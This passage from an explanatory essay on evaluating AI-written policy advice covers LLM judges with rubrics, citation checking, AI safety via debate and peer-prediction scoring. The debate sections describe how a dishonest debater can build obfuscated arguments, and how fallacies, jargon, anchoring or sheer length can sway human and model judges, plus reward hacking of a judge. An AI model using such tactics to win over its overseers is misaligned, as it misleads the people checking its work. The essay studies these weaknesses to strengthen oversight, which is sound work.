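Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 1,615 pairs of a research report and a criterion, each with a verdict that people had checked. They used *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' average of 94.5%. Judges generally did worse on reasoning and facts than on format. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic.

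Accuracy was lower in LIFESEARCH, where 11 combinations of model and settings scored between 76% and 84% on 402 criteria. One reason may be that Peng and colleagues had already removed ambiguous criteria. The most consistent judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99% of criteria but was the least accurate of the 11. A majority vote over the three runs never raised accuracy by more than about 0.4 points.

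Judges tend to make two kinds of mistake. They may pass a memo that only partly meets a criterion, such as one that gives only the cost of building when the criterion requires a cost comparison. They may also fail a memo for missing something the criterion doesn't require, such as a table for the comparison. Leading models often make these mistakes on different criteria. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models' errors on research reports overlapped by only 16.1% on average.

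The choice of judge can therefore change the result. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to grade three deep research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 expert-written criteria. The table shows the scores from their two judges and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ResearcherBench's original judge.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
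|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that required critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003, compared with 0.219 for Gemini 3 Flash). The older judge put OpenAI's system slightly ahead.

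The choice of judge also changed the level of the scores. If a government accepted only systems that scored at least 0.70, OpenAI's system would pass with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and fail with Sonnet 4.5. The evaluator therefore needs to check the judge against some human verdicts before setting a threshold.

Adding more judges doesn't always help. In the test on chatbot conversations, a majority vote among three models from different companies chose the right label 57.1% of the time, while the best of the three was right 60.4% of the time on its own. The other two were much weaker and could outvote it.

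### Why accurate verdicts can add up to a poor judgement

The total score from a long rubric can be nearly right despite many random grading mistakes. If a judge gets 10% of 306 equally weighted criteria wrong at random, the total will typically change by less than 2 percentage points. When the total disagrees with experts, the choice of criteria or the way the evaluator combines them is therefore a more likely cause than random mistakes.

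DRBench Pro gives unusually clear evidence that accurate verdicts on individual criteria don't guarantee a score that matches experts' views of the whole report. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed closely with people on 3,695 individual verdicts. Its macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict, was 0.893 out of 1 with two levels of verdict and 0.806 with three. Three experts also separately rated the overall quality of 72 reports. The share of criteria that a report met had an average rank correlation of only 0.597 with their ratings.

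Huang and colleagues then combined the same verdicts into separate scores for breadth and depth. For breadth, every main subject counts equally. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria about security and two about skills. A memo that meets only the eight about security would score 80% on a simple count but 50% if the two subjects counted equally. For depth, a report earns more for following a chain of connected facts than for mentioning isolated details. The final score is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report with 0.8 for breadth and 0.2 for depth gets 0.4.

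This raised the correlation with the experts to 0.833 without changing any verdicts. The comparison may favour the new formula, because the experts also rated breadth and depth and may have had them in mind when they rated overall quality.

Even a well-combined score can put too much weight on coverage, because coverage is easier to check than synthesis and rubrics tend to contain more criteria about it. A judge can quickly see whether a memo mentions electricity prices, but not whether it gives them the right importance. Hwang and colleagues asked experts how fully each report covered what they expected and which report they preferred. Among experts judging questions in or near their own field, the benchmark's coverage score matched their ratings of coverage in 58% of 60 pairs, but matched their overall preferences in only 25%. Its correlation with those preferences was zero.

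Rewarding coverage can also favour long reports. Across 12 systems in LIFESEARCH, the correlation between average report length and score was 0.60. Longer reports may contain more useful information, but a minister with ten minutes to read might prefer a short memo that covers fewer points and weighs them well.

A rubric also rewards only what its author thought of. Suppose a second memo is identical to the adviser's, except that it drops the claim that waiting would make it too late to build and instead suggests that the government could reserve a grid connection now and decide later. This memo includes a useful option that the adviser missed, but it fails the criterion about waiting and scores 0.40 instead of 0.50. Neutral wording, such as "explains how waiting would affect the time needed to build", would remove the penalty, but the new idea still would not raise the score. The evaluator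 could add a criterion for important points not on the list, but the judge would then have to decide what is important, which is the kind of judgement the rubric was meant to avoid.

Adding up points can hide a decisive mistake too. Suppose a treaty exempts the country from export limits, and the rubric's author adds a criterion worth 3 points for mentioning it. A memo that overlooked the treaty but met every other positive criterion without contradicting itself would score 10/13, or 0.77, even though its main reason for building was wrong. Failing any memo that misses the treaty would be safer. If the rubric's author doesn't know about the treaty either, the memo could get full marks.

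Experts also disagree about what matters most. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert's preferences mostly followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims, so no single set of weights could match both.

### Comparing reports side by side

One remedy is to score reports individually only on what a judge can check in a single report, and to compare reports on the rest. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 40 tasks, 360 reports from nine systems and 1,099 criteria that people had reviewed. The judge, GPT-5.5, uses 776 of the criteria to score individual reports from 1 to 5, mostly on whether they do what the task asked. It uses the other 323 to compare pairs of reports, mainly on reasoning, synthesis and readability, and judges each pair in both orders.

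The researchers compared this hybrid method and several alternatives with human preferences on 80 pairs of reports:

| Method | Preferences matched |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | 69 of 80 (86%) |
| Ask GPT-5.5 which whole report is better | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| Comparisons only | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| Separate scores only | 62 of 80 (78%) |
| Rubrics from the original benchmarks | 51 of 80 (64%) |

The hybrid method matched people's preferences far more often than the original rubrics did, though some of those rubrics were used with different judges, which may explain part of the gap. It matched only two more preferences than simply asking which report was better, a difference that could easily be chance. It also missed all seven pairs that people had called ties. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two memos people would prefer may not need a rubric. The criteria are still useful for finding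 out why one memo is better and whether either is good enough.

These figures aren't directly comparable to the 51.6% in Hwang and colleagues' study, although they look far better. Hwang and colleagues found that agreement rises substantially when the systems clearly differ in quality, and several of the systems they compared were close.

Comparison helped more when the differences were small. Wu and colleagues had an AI model make a better, a worse and an equally good version of each of 40 reports, and people confirmed 119 of the changes. The hybrid method recognised 32 of the 40 improvements. When the judge scored each version separately on the same matters, it recognised only 6 and usually rated the two versions equal. A judge may give both versions 4 out of 5 even though it could tell them apart in a side-by-side comparison.

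The hybrid method was much worse at noticing damage, recognising only 19 of the 40 revisions that made the text worse. The researchers used these same revisions to choose the cut-off for calling two versions equal, so all the methods may do worse on new ones. If officials revise the memo, they shouldn't rely on such a judge to detect whether they have made it worse.

### Checking citations separately

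A judge who reads only the report can confirm that the report cites a source but not that the source supports the claim. Several benchmarks therefore check citations in a separate step. Hwang and colleagues had experts and a model check the same claims. The model was usually more lenient than the experts, and the two agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had adequate support and 75% of the time on whether a citation was relevant to the claim.

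Reports also contain many claims without a citation of their own. If the memo cites a source for delays in chip deliveries and says in the next sentence that they will last until 2029, a simple checker would skip the second claim. DEER's checker looks for earlier sentences that such a claim depends on and tests the claim against their sources. Automated checkers still make mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that its own checker may fail to find crucial evidence, miss a nuance in a source, or overlook a minor claim inside a long sentence.

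In CompareDR, checking important claims against outside sources left agreement with human preferences unchanged, at 69 of 80. The checks may still be useful, because human preferences are a poor test of fact-checking. People can prefer a report that contains a false figure, especially if they don't look it up.

DEER's results show why the evaluator should report the two kinds of score separately. GPT-5.2 without web search scored 6.2 out of 10 for sound analysis, ahead of OpenAI's deep research system at 5.3. But it scored only 2.1 for information integrity, which depends on whether sources support the claims, while the deep research system scored 7.0. A model that can't search is unlikely to cite good sources, so the low score doesn't prove that GPT-5.2's claims were false. Still, a government that saw only the analysis scores would choose GPT-5.2's report, even though its claims would be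 harder to check.

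## Judging by debate

A rubric can't penalise a mistake that its author didn't foresee. *Debate* assigns a second model to find such mistakes. The two models argue for opposite sides, and a less capable judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't judge unaided, but an evaluator can also use it to test advice.

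### The procedure

1. Give two debaters the same question and have each commit to an answer.
2. Have them make short statements in turn, or at the same time so that neither gets the last word.
3. Let them quote from sources that are too long for the judge to read, and check that the quotations are genuine.
4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.
5. Have the judge decide which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss.

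Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought decisive, not a full list of reasons for and against each place. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska.

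In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments assign the sides, so that one debater must defend a wrong answer and researchers can count how often the judge picks the right one.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge decides, much as a government normally reads an adviser's memo arguing for one option without hearing from an opponent. If judges do no better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent hasn't helped them.

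### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false answer has to make every step look right, while the opponent has to expose only one flawed step. Irving and colleagues support the claim with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, but they think researchers have to test the claim in each setting.

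Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million. The judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but can't check a million of them. Alice therefore also has to state how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is false, either the two figures don't add up to it or at least one of them is false too. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left, which the judge can check. Alice's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth at the start.

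The general theorem covers any judge who works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the judge's effort grows only moderately with the length of the question. Such a judge can check a single answer and its supporting evidence for problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a probably much larger class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

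The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. In the example, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false, so he may have to count the primes himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with far more time. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check, which gives up much of the advantage of examining only the disputed part.

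Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, it picked the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name its false digit in advance. An evaluator should therefore make both sides commit to a position before they argue.

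### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found a weakness they could not fix. They explain in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

The simplest example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide all the possible factors into ten ranges and say that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it will probably contain no factor, and the judge will see that the dishonest debater was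 right about the only range they checked.

The judge could rule against a debater who can't locate an error. But an honest debater with a long, correct argument could also face an opponent who says it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other doubts without saying where it fails.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through the prime number trick, because factoring is famously hard. They found physics questions more worrying, such as one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The debater keeps adding plausible subclaims that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but that have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of them, the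 debater has several false claims to build on, and the opponent may not know which ones are false.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They also believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident, even if the expert can't write down steps that would convince an outsider.

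### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing what the honest opponent has to do. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The *prover* answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability for each subclaim.
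3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more when the error is larger. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is will probably choose a range without one and say that 90% is too low. That is correct, but the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, or about 1 percentage point if the prover splits that range into ten as well. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw.

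The method has to reward honest provers too, and this requires two conditions. The prover must know the answers to its own subclaims, and the argument must be *stable*. (This kind of stability concerns the structure of an argument, not the wording of a question.) An argument is stable with parameter ρ if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. A low ρ means that small errors do little damage.

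Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to switch sides, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study therefore makes the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1/0.25 = 4. An argument with 30 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 30, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 30% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

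If the prover can find only an unstable argument, it loses even when its answer is true. Rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one, but this rule could exclude much strategic advice. The memo's cost calculation is unstable in the ordinary sense, because a small error in its estimate of the probability of losing access could reverse the result. A debate of this kind might reject sound cases for both building and renting.

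The guarantee also applies to average rewards over many debates, which matter for training, so it doesn't ensure that the judge will be right about any particular memo. The estimator needs exponentially more computation as the number of subclaims in a round grows, so each round can have only a few. A July 2026 revision redefined stability to correct an error in the original version's main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave tests with language models to future work.

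### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Experiments on debate use questions with known answers so researchers can check whether the judge was right. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But when researchers let the judge see all the evidence, the benefit became small or disappeared. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text rather than exposing bad reasoning.

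*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hidden evidence on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it decided whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer chose and defended its own answer without a critic. The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which counts both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones as mistakes. The last two columns cover the transcripts that the researchers reviewed, and show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

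| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
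| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the debaters had written. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the gain depends partly on the prompt, as the range for the large Qwen model shows.

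Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A proposer's explanation tends to make a judge more favourable to any answer, but the critic gives the judge a specific reason to disagree, such as an input on which the program fails.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. An evaluator with little time could therefore have an independent model write one critique of the memo and give both to the judge, instead of running a full debate.

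### Measuring what judges believed beforehand

A judge can be right after a debate because of the debate or because it already knew the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, distinguished these cases by asking judges for their answer before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, each arguing for one statement in at most 100 words per turn.

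The researchers also recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each general topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft have ever existed. This let them count how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them. The study had 507 human participants. The table shows some of the results, with asterisks marking changes significant at the 5% level.

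| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3%* |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6%* |

People gained about 16 points from debate and GPT-5.2 gained fewer than 6, because GPT-5.2 could already answer most of the questions correctly. Reading only the last column would give the false impression that debate works far better with GPT-5.2 as the judge than with people.

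Of the two model judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 declined, but neither change is strong evidence by itself. The improvement was only just significant (p = 0.044), and the decline narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.068). Three other commercial models showed no significant change, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not by too much. Other research finds that oversight succeeds less often as this gap widens.

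Some model judges were also instructed to start from a false belief about the topic. The results were again mixed. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model may keep defending the belief just to follow the instruction.

The 16-point gain in human accuracy is less impressive than it looks. People in the debate condition started below 50%, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. Judging from the percentages, 53 of 92 people were right afterwards, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Another group, who read a debate and then discussed it with each other, provides stronger evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and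 was almost unchanged, at 62.2%, after the discussion.

An evaluator should therefore use several judges and combine their votes instead of asking them to reach a consensus. Recording the judges' confidence also helps. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 28% of the judgements met that threshold.

### When a debate measures persuasiveness

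A debater can win because it has the better argument or because it is more skilled at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) shows how large the effect of skill could be. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems changed people's minds more than laypeople, professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The human experts were less persuasive even when they chose the issue, researched it in advance and could win £1,000. In one experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

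These conversations had one persuader, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They are another reason not to trust how convincing an official finds the memo. They also suggest that an official who tested the adviser by arguing with it in writing could be right and still lose the argument.

The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. Information can persuade because it is true and relevant, so the AI's success doesn't show that it misled people. But a judge can't check dozens of claims in a few minutes, and a debater might win by making more claims than an opponent can answer.

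The persuasiveness of two debaters might cancel out, but only if they argue in equally persuasive ways. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side uses a manipulative style. They wrote AI debates about four detective stories, where one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side also used logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or *anchoring*, which exploits people's tendency to stick to what they hear first. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

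These styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average fallacy or piece of jargon may have less effect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. Those participants sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

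Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference may reflect easier mysteries rather than speaking order, because the true side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and second in the other two. Judges who said they relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who mentioned other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that directs them to the evidence, but have not tested this.

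Limits on length are a more established precaution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions before a weaker model judge. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge remained reliable for much longer than when it saw only the solutions, and the trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6%. However, the limits sometimes leave a critic too little space to explain a real flaw.

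An evaluator can test for persuasiveness by running each debate twice, with the two models switching sides. If one model wins both times, once arguing for building and once for renting, the verdict depends on the debater. If building wins both times, the judge is responding to the position, though perhaps only because the judge preferred building from the start. The evaluator can also give the same judges and debaters similar questions with known answers and count how often the right side wins.

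Even supporters of debate treat the link between winning and honesty as unproven. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists it among four claims that researchers would have to establish before relying on debate to show that an AI system is safe.

### Strategy and philosophy

The government's decision lacks several features that make debate work on factual questions. The main theoretical argument for debate is that it helps expose lies, but building and renting might both be reasonable, and a debate with one winner can make a close call look like a clear victory.

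Barnes and Christiano partly avoid this problem by asking which answer is better instead of which is true. But which answer is better can depend on the judge's values. In the holiday debate, Bali's warmth counts in its favour only if the traveller likes warm weather. Likewise, a judge who strongly values national independence may choose building after any competent debate. Ministers would then learn about the judge's priorities, which may differ from their own.

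Irving and colleagues would also let debaters argue that a question is too close to call, and have the judge reward them if they justify that claim. The rule has to be strict enough that debaters don't plead ignorance about everything. An evaluator would notice if debaters did this constantly, but might not notice if they did it too rarely.

Advice also often rests on many small considerations. A debate that follows one line of argument can settle whether a grid connection takes three years, but not how much that delay should matter relative to cost, skills and security. Refuting one point shouldn't be enough to win when the other points still support the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent gains by attacking a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They acknowledge that people often find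 such arguments hard to judge.

Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. In philosophy, a judge with a strong intuition, such as certainty that people have free will, may find every argument against it weak and never accept one. If Cooper and colleagues are right that people can agree about arguments while disagreeing about conclusions, it may be better to use debate to produce strong critiques for people to rate, without declaring a winner.

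Nobody has shown that the gains on code and logic carry over to questions without ground truth. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can help by breaking a vague judgement into smaller objections that a judge can check, but they did not test this. Their main condition is also hard to apply, because nobody can measure whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising good strategy. The models' scores on rating philosophical arguments could serve as a weak substitute for that measurement.

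### A debate on the memo

Suppose the evaluator has two copies of one model debate whether the government should build or rent. Using copies keeps their skill about equal. Each writes an opening of at most 300 words, then critiques the other's opening in at most 150 words. Both write at the same time in each round, and half of the judges read the case for building before the case for renting.

The building side argues that renters have a 0.35 chance of losing access, which gives an expected loss of £280 million. The renting side replies that the memo's probabilities are inconsistent, since 0.35 and 0.15 don't add up to 0.40. It also quotes a clause in which the main supplier promises to keep serving existing customers, and argues that the 0.35 should be 0.25. A judge with no knowledge of export limits can check both the sum and the quotation. Whether the promise would still hold under new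 limits is a legal question, so the evaluator should ask a lawyer instead of deciding it by which side writes better.

Each judge fills in a record before reading anything from the debaters and again at the end. One of them might look like this:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better? | Build | Rent |
| How confident are you, from 0 to 100? | 60 | 70 |
| How likely are renters to lose access? | 0.35 | 0.25 |
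| What are greater certainty and the engineers' training worth? | £50 million | £50 million |
| Which statement changed your mind most? | | The quoted promise |
| What did you check yourself? | | The sum and the quotation |

This record shows that the judge changed sides because of a factual claim. To justify building, greater certainty and training must be worth £20 million if the probability is 0.35, or £100 million if it is 0.25. The judge values them at £50 million, which is enough in the first case but not the second. If the lawyer finds that the promise is worthless, the evaluator knows which figure to change back and that the verdict will probably change too.

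Suppose instead that the probability had stayed at 0.35 while the judge's value for certainty and training fell from £50 million to £10 million. The verdict would again switch from building to renting. An argument can be a good reason to reconsider one's values, but if the judge can't name that argument, style may have caused the change. In either case, ministers should set the value for certainty and training themselves.

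Judges should also note which option they favour after each round. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate isn't working if, at the end, every new statement still changes which side the judge favours. If that happens, the evaluator can add a round or report that the debate did not settle the question.

One debate should change the government's confidence only a little. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were right 57.6% of the time. If a judge that accurate chooses renting, an undecided official should become only 57.6% confident in renting. That figure comes from questions with one right answer, so it may not hold for the government's decision. The debate also compared only two of the memo's three options, so the evaluator would have to run another to compare renting with waiting.

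## Scoring answers by comparing them with other answers

The result of a debate depends on the quality of the judge who decides it. Some methods need no judge and instead score each answer by comparing it with the answers other people or models gave to the same question.

The simplest version, paying people for agreeing with the majority, can reward dishonest answers. If most of a panel is likely to say "build", someone who favours waiting would earn more by saying "build" too. To remove that incentive, a score has to account for how common people expected each answer to be.

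### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

To measure the surprise, the evaluator takes the logarithm of an answer's actual share, subtracts the logarithm of each respondent's prediction, and averages the results. This gives the *information score*:

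Information score of answer k = (1/n) × Σᵣ (ln xₖ − ln yₖᵣ) = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ)

Here n is the number of respondents, xₖ is the share who gave answer k, yₖᵣ is the share that respondent r predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the predictions. Suppose 100 experts say what the government should do:

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 50% | 62% | ln(0.50/0.62) = −0.22 |
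| Rent | 20% | 20% | ln(0.20/0.20) = 0 |
| Wait | 30% | 15% | ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 |

Geometric means can add up to less than 100%. Everyone who said "wait" earns 0.69, although more people said "build". Respondents also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose all the experts start out believing that either 10% or 40% of the group privately favours waiting, and that the two are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, an expert who favours waiting raises the probability of the 40% case to 0.8 and predicts a share of 34%. An expert who doesn't favour waiting lowers it to 0.4 and predicts 22%. The average prediction falls between these figures, so experts who favour waiting expect "wait" to be more common than predicted, and the others expect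 it to be less common. If everyone else in a large group is honest, the expected information scores are:

| Honest view | Says "wait" | Says something else |
|---|---|---|
| Favours waiting | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Doesn't favour waiting | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether the rule works on real people. They showed 133 participants 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know, and they claimed more of the invented ones. But participants who could also win $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed fewer invented items than people with no incentive.

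This is good evidence that the score discourages people from lying about what they know, but not that it identifies the right answer to a hard question, because everyone on a panel can be honest and still be wrong.

### What the truth serum assumes

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four assumptions behind Prelec's theorem. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed (a *common prior*), and those beliefs must treat all respondents alike. Given the true distribution of opinions, knowing one person's opinion must not help predict another's. The group must also be large enough that no single answer noticeably changes the totals.

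In a panel of eight, each response changes an answer's share by 12.5 percentage points. If one panellist gives an odd answer that the others predicted would get 2% of responses, it scores ln(0.125/0.02), or 1.83, merely because one panellist gave it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an example that needs at least 16 responses.

Without a common prior, the rule can give low scores to the people with the most useful knowledge. Suppose an engineer favours waiting because of something few others know about chip deliveries. She expects only 5% of the panel to agree with her but thinks the average prediction will be 15%. She would therefore expect an honest answer to score ln(0.05/0.15), or −1.10, and would do better to hide her view. An evaluator can use the predictions to check whether respondents share a prior, but the 2024 review found no study that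 reported doing this.

Weaver and Prelec accept that real surveys are unlikely to meet the theorem's assumptions. Their experiment suggests that the rule can still work when those assumptions don't hold, at least for simple questions about what people recognise.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal scoring* can work when an evaluator has only a dozen or two good forecasters, because it relies on their skill rather than their number. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work carefully does best by working carefully too and reporting what they find.

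Other strategies are also stable. If three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all answer 0, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that this stops working if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always researches the question properly, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

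In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 participants answered ten questions about 30 June 2021, such as what the price of oil would be and how many vaccinations India would have given. Depending on their group, they could win prizes for being close to the real outcomes, for being close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, or by random draw. The table shows median errors relative to the random-draw group's average, in standard deviations. More negative values mean more accurate forecasts.

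| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring and scoring on outcomes did not differ significantly for central forecasts (p = 0.40), but scoring on outcomes worked better when forecasters also had to give a range of possible values (p = 0.03). Both methods clearly beat the random draw, though part of that benefit may come from giving people any reason to try. The median participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, compared with 37 in the random-draw group. Participants were also predicting the forecasts of a panel that was more accurate than they were, and nobody knows which forecasters would be more accurate about export limits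 in 2029.

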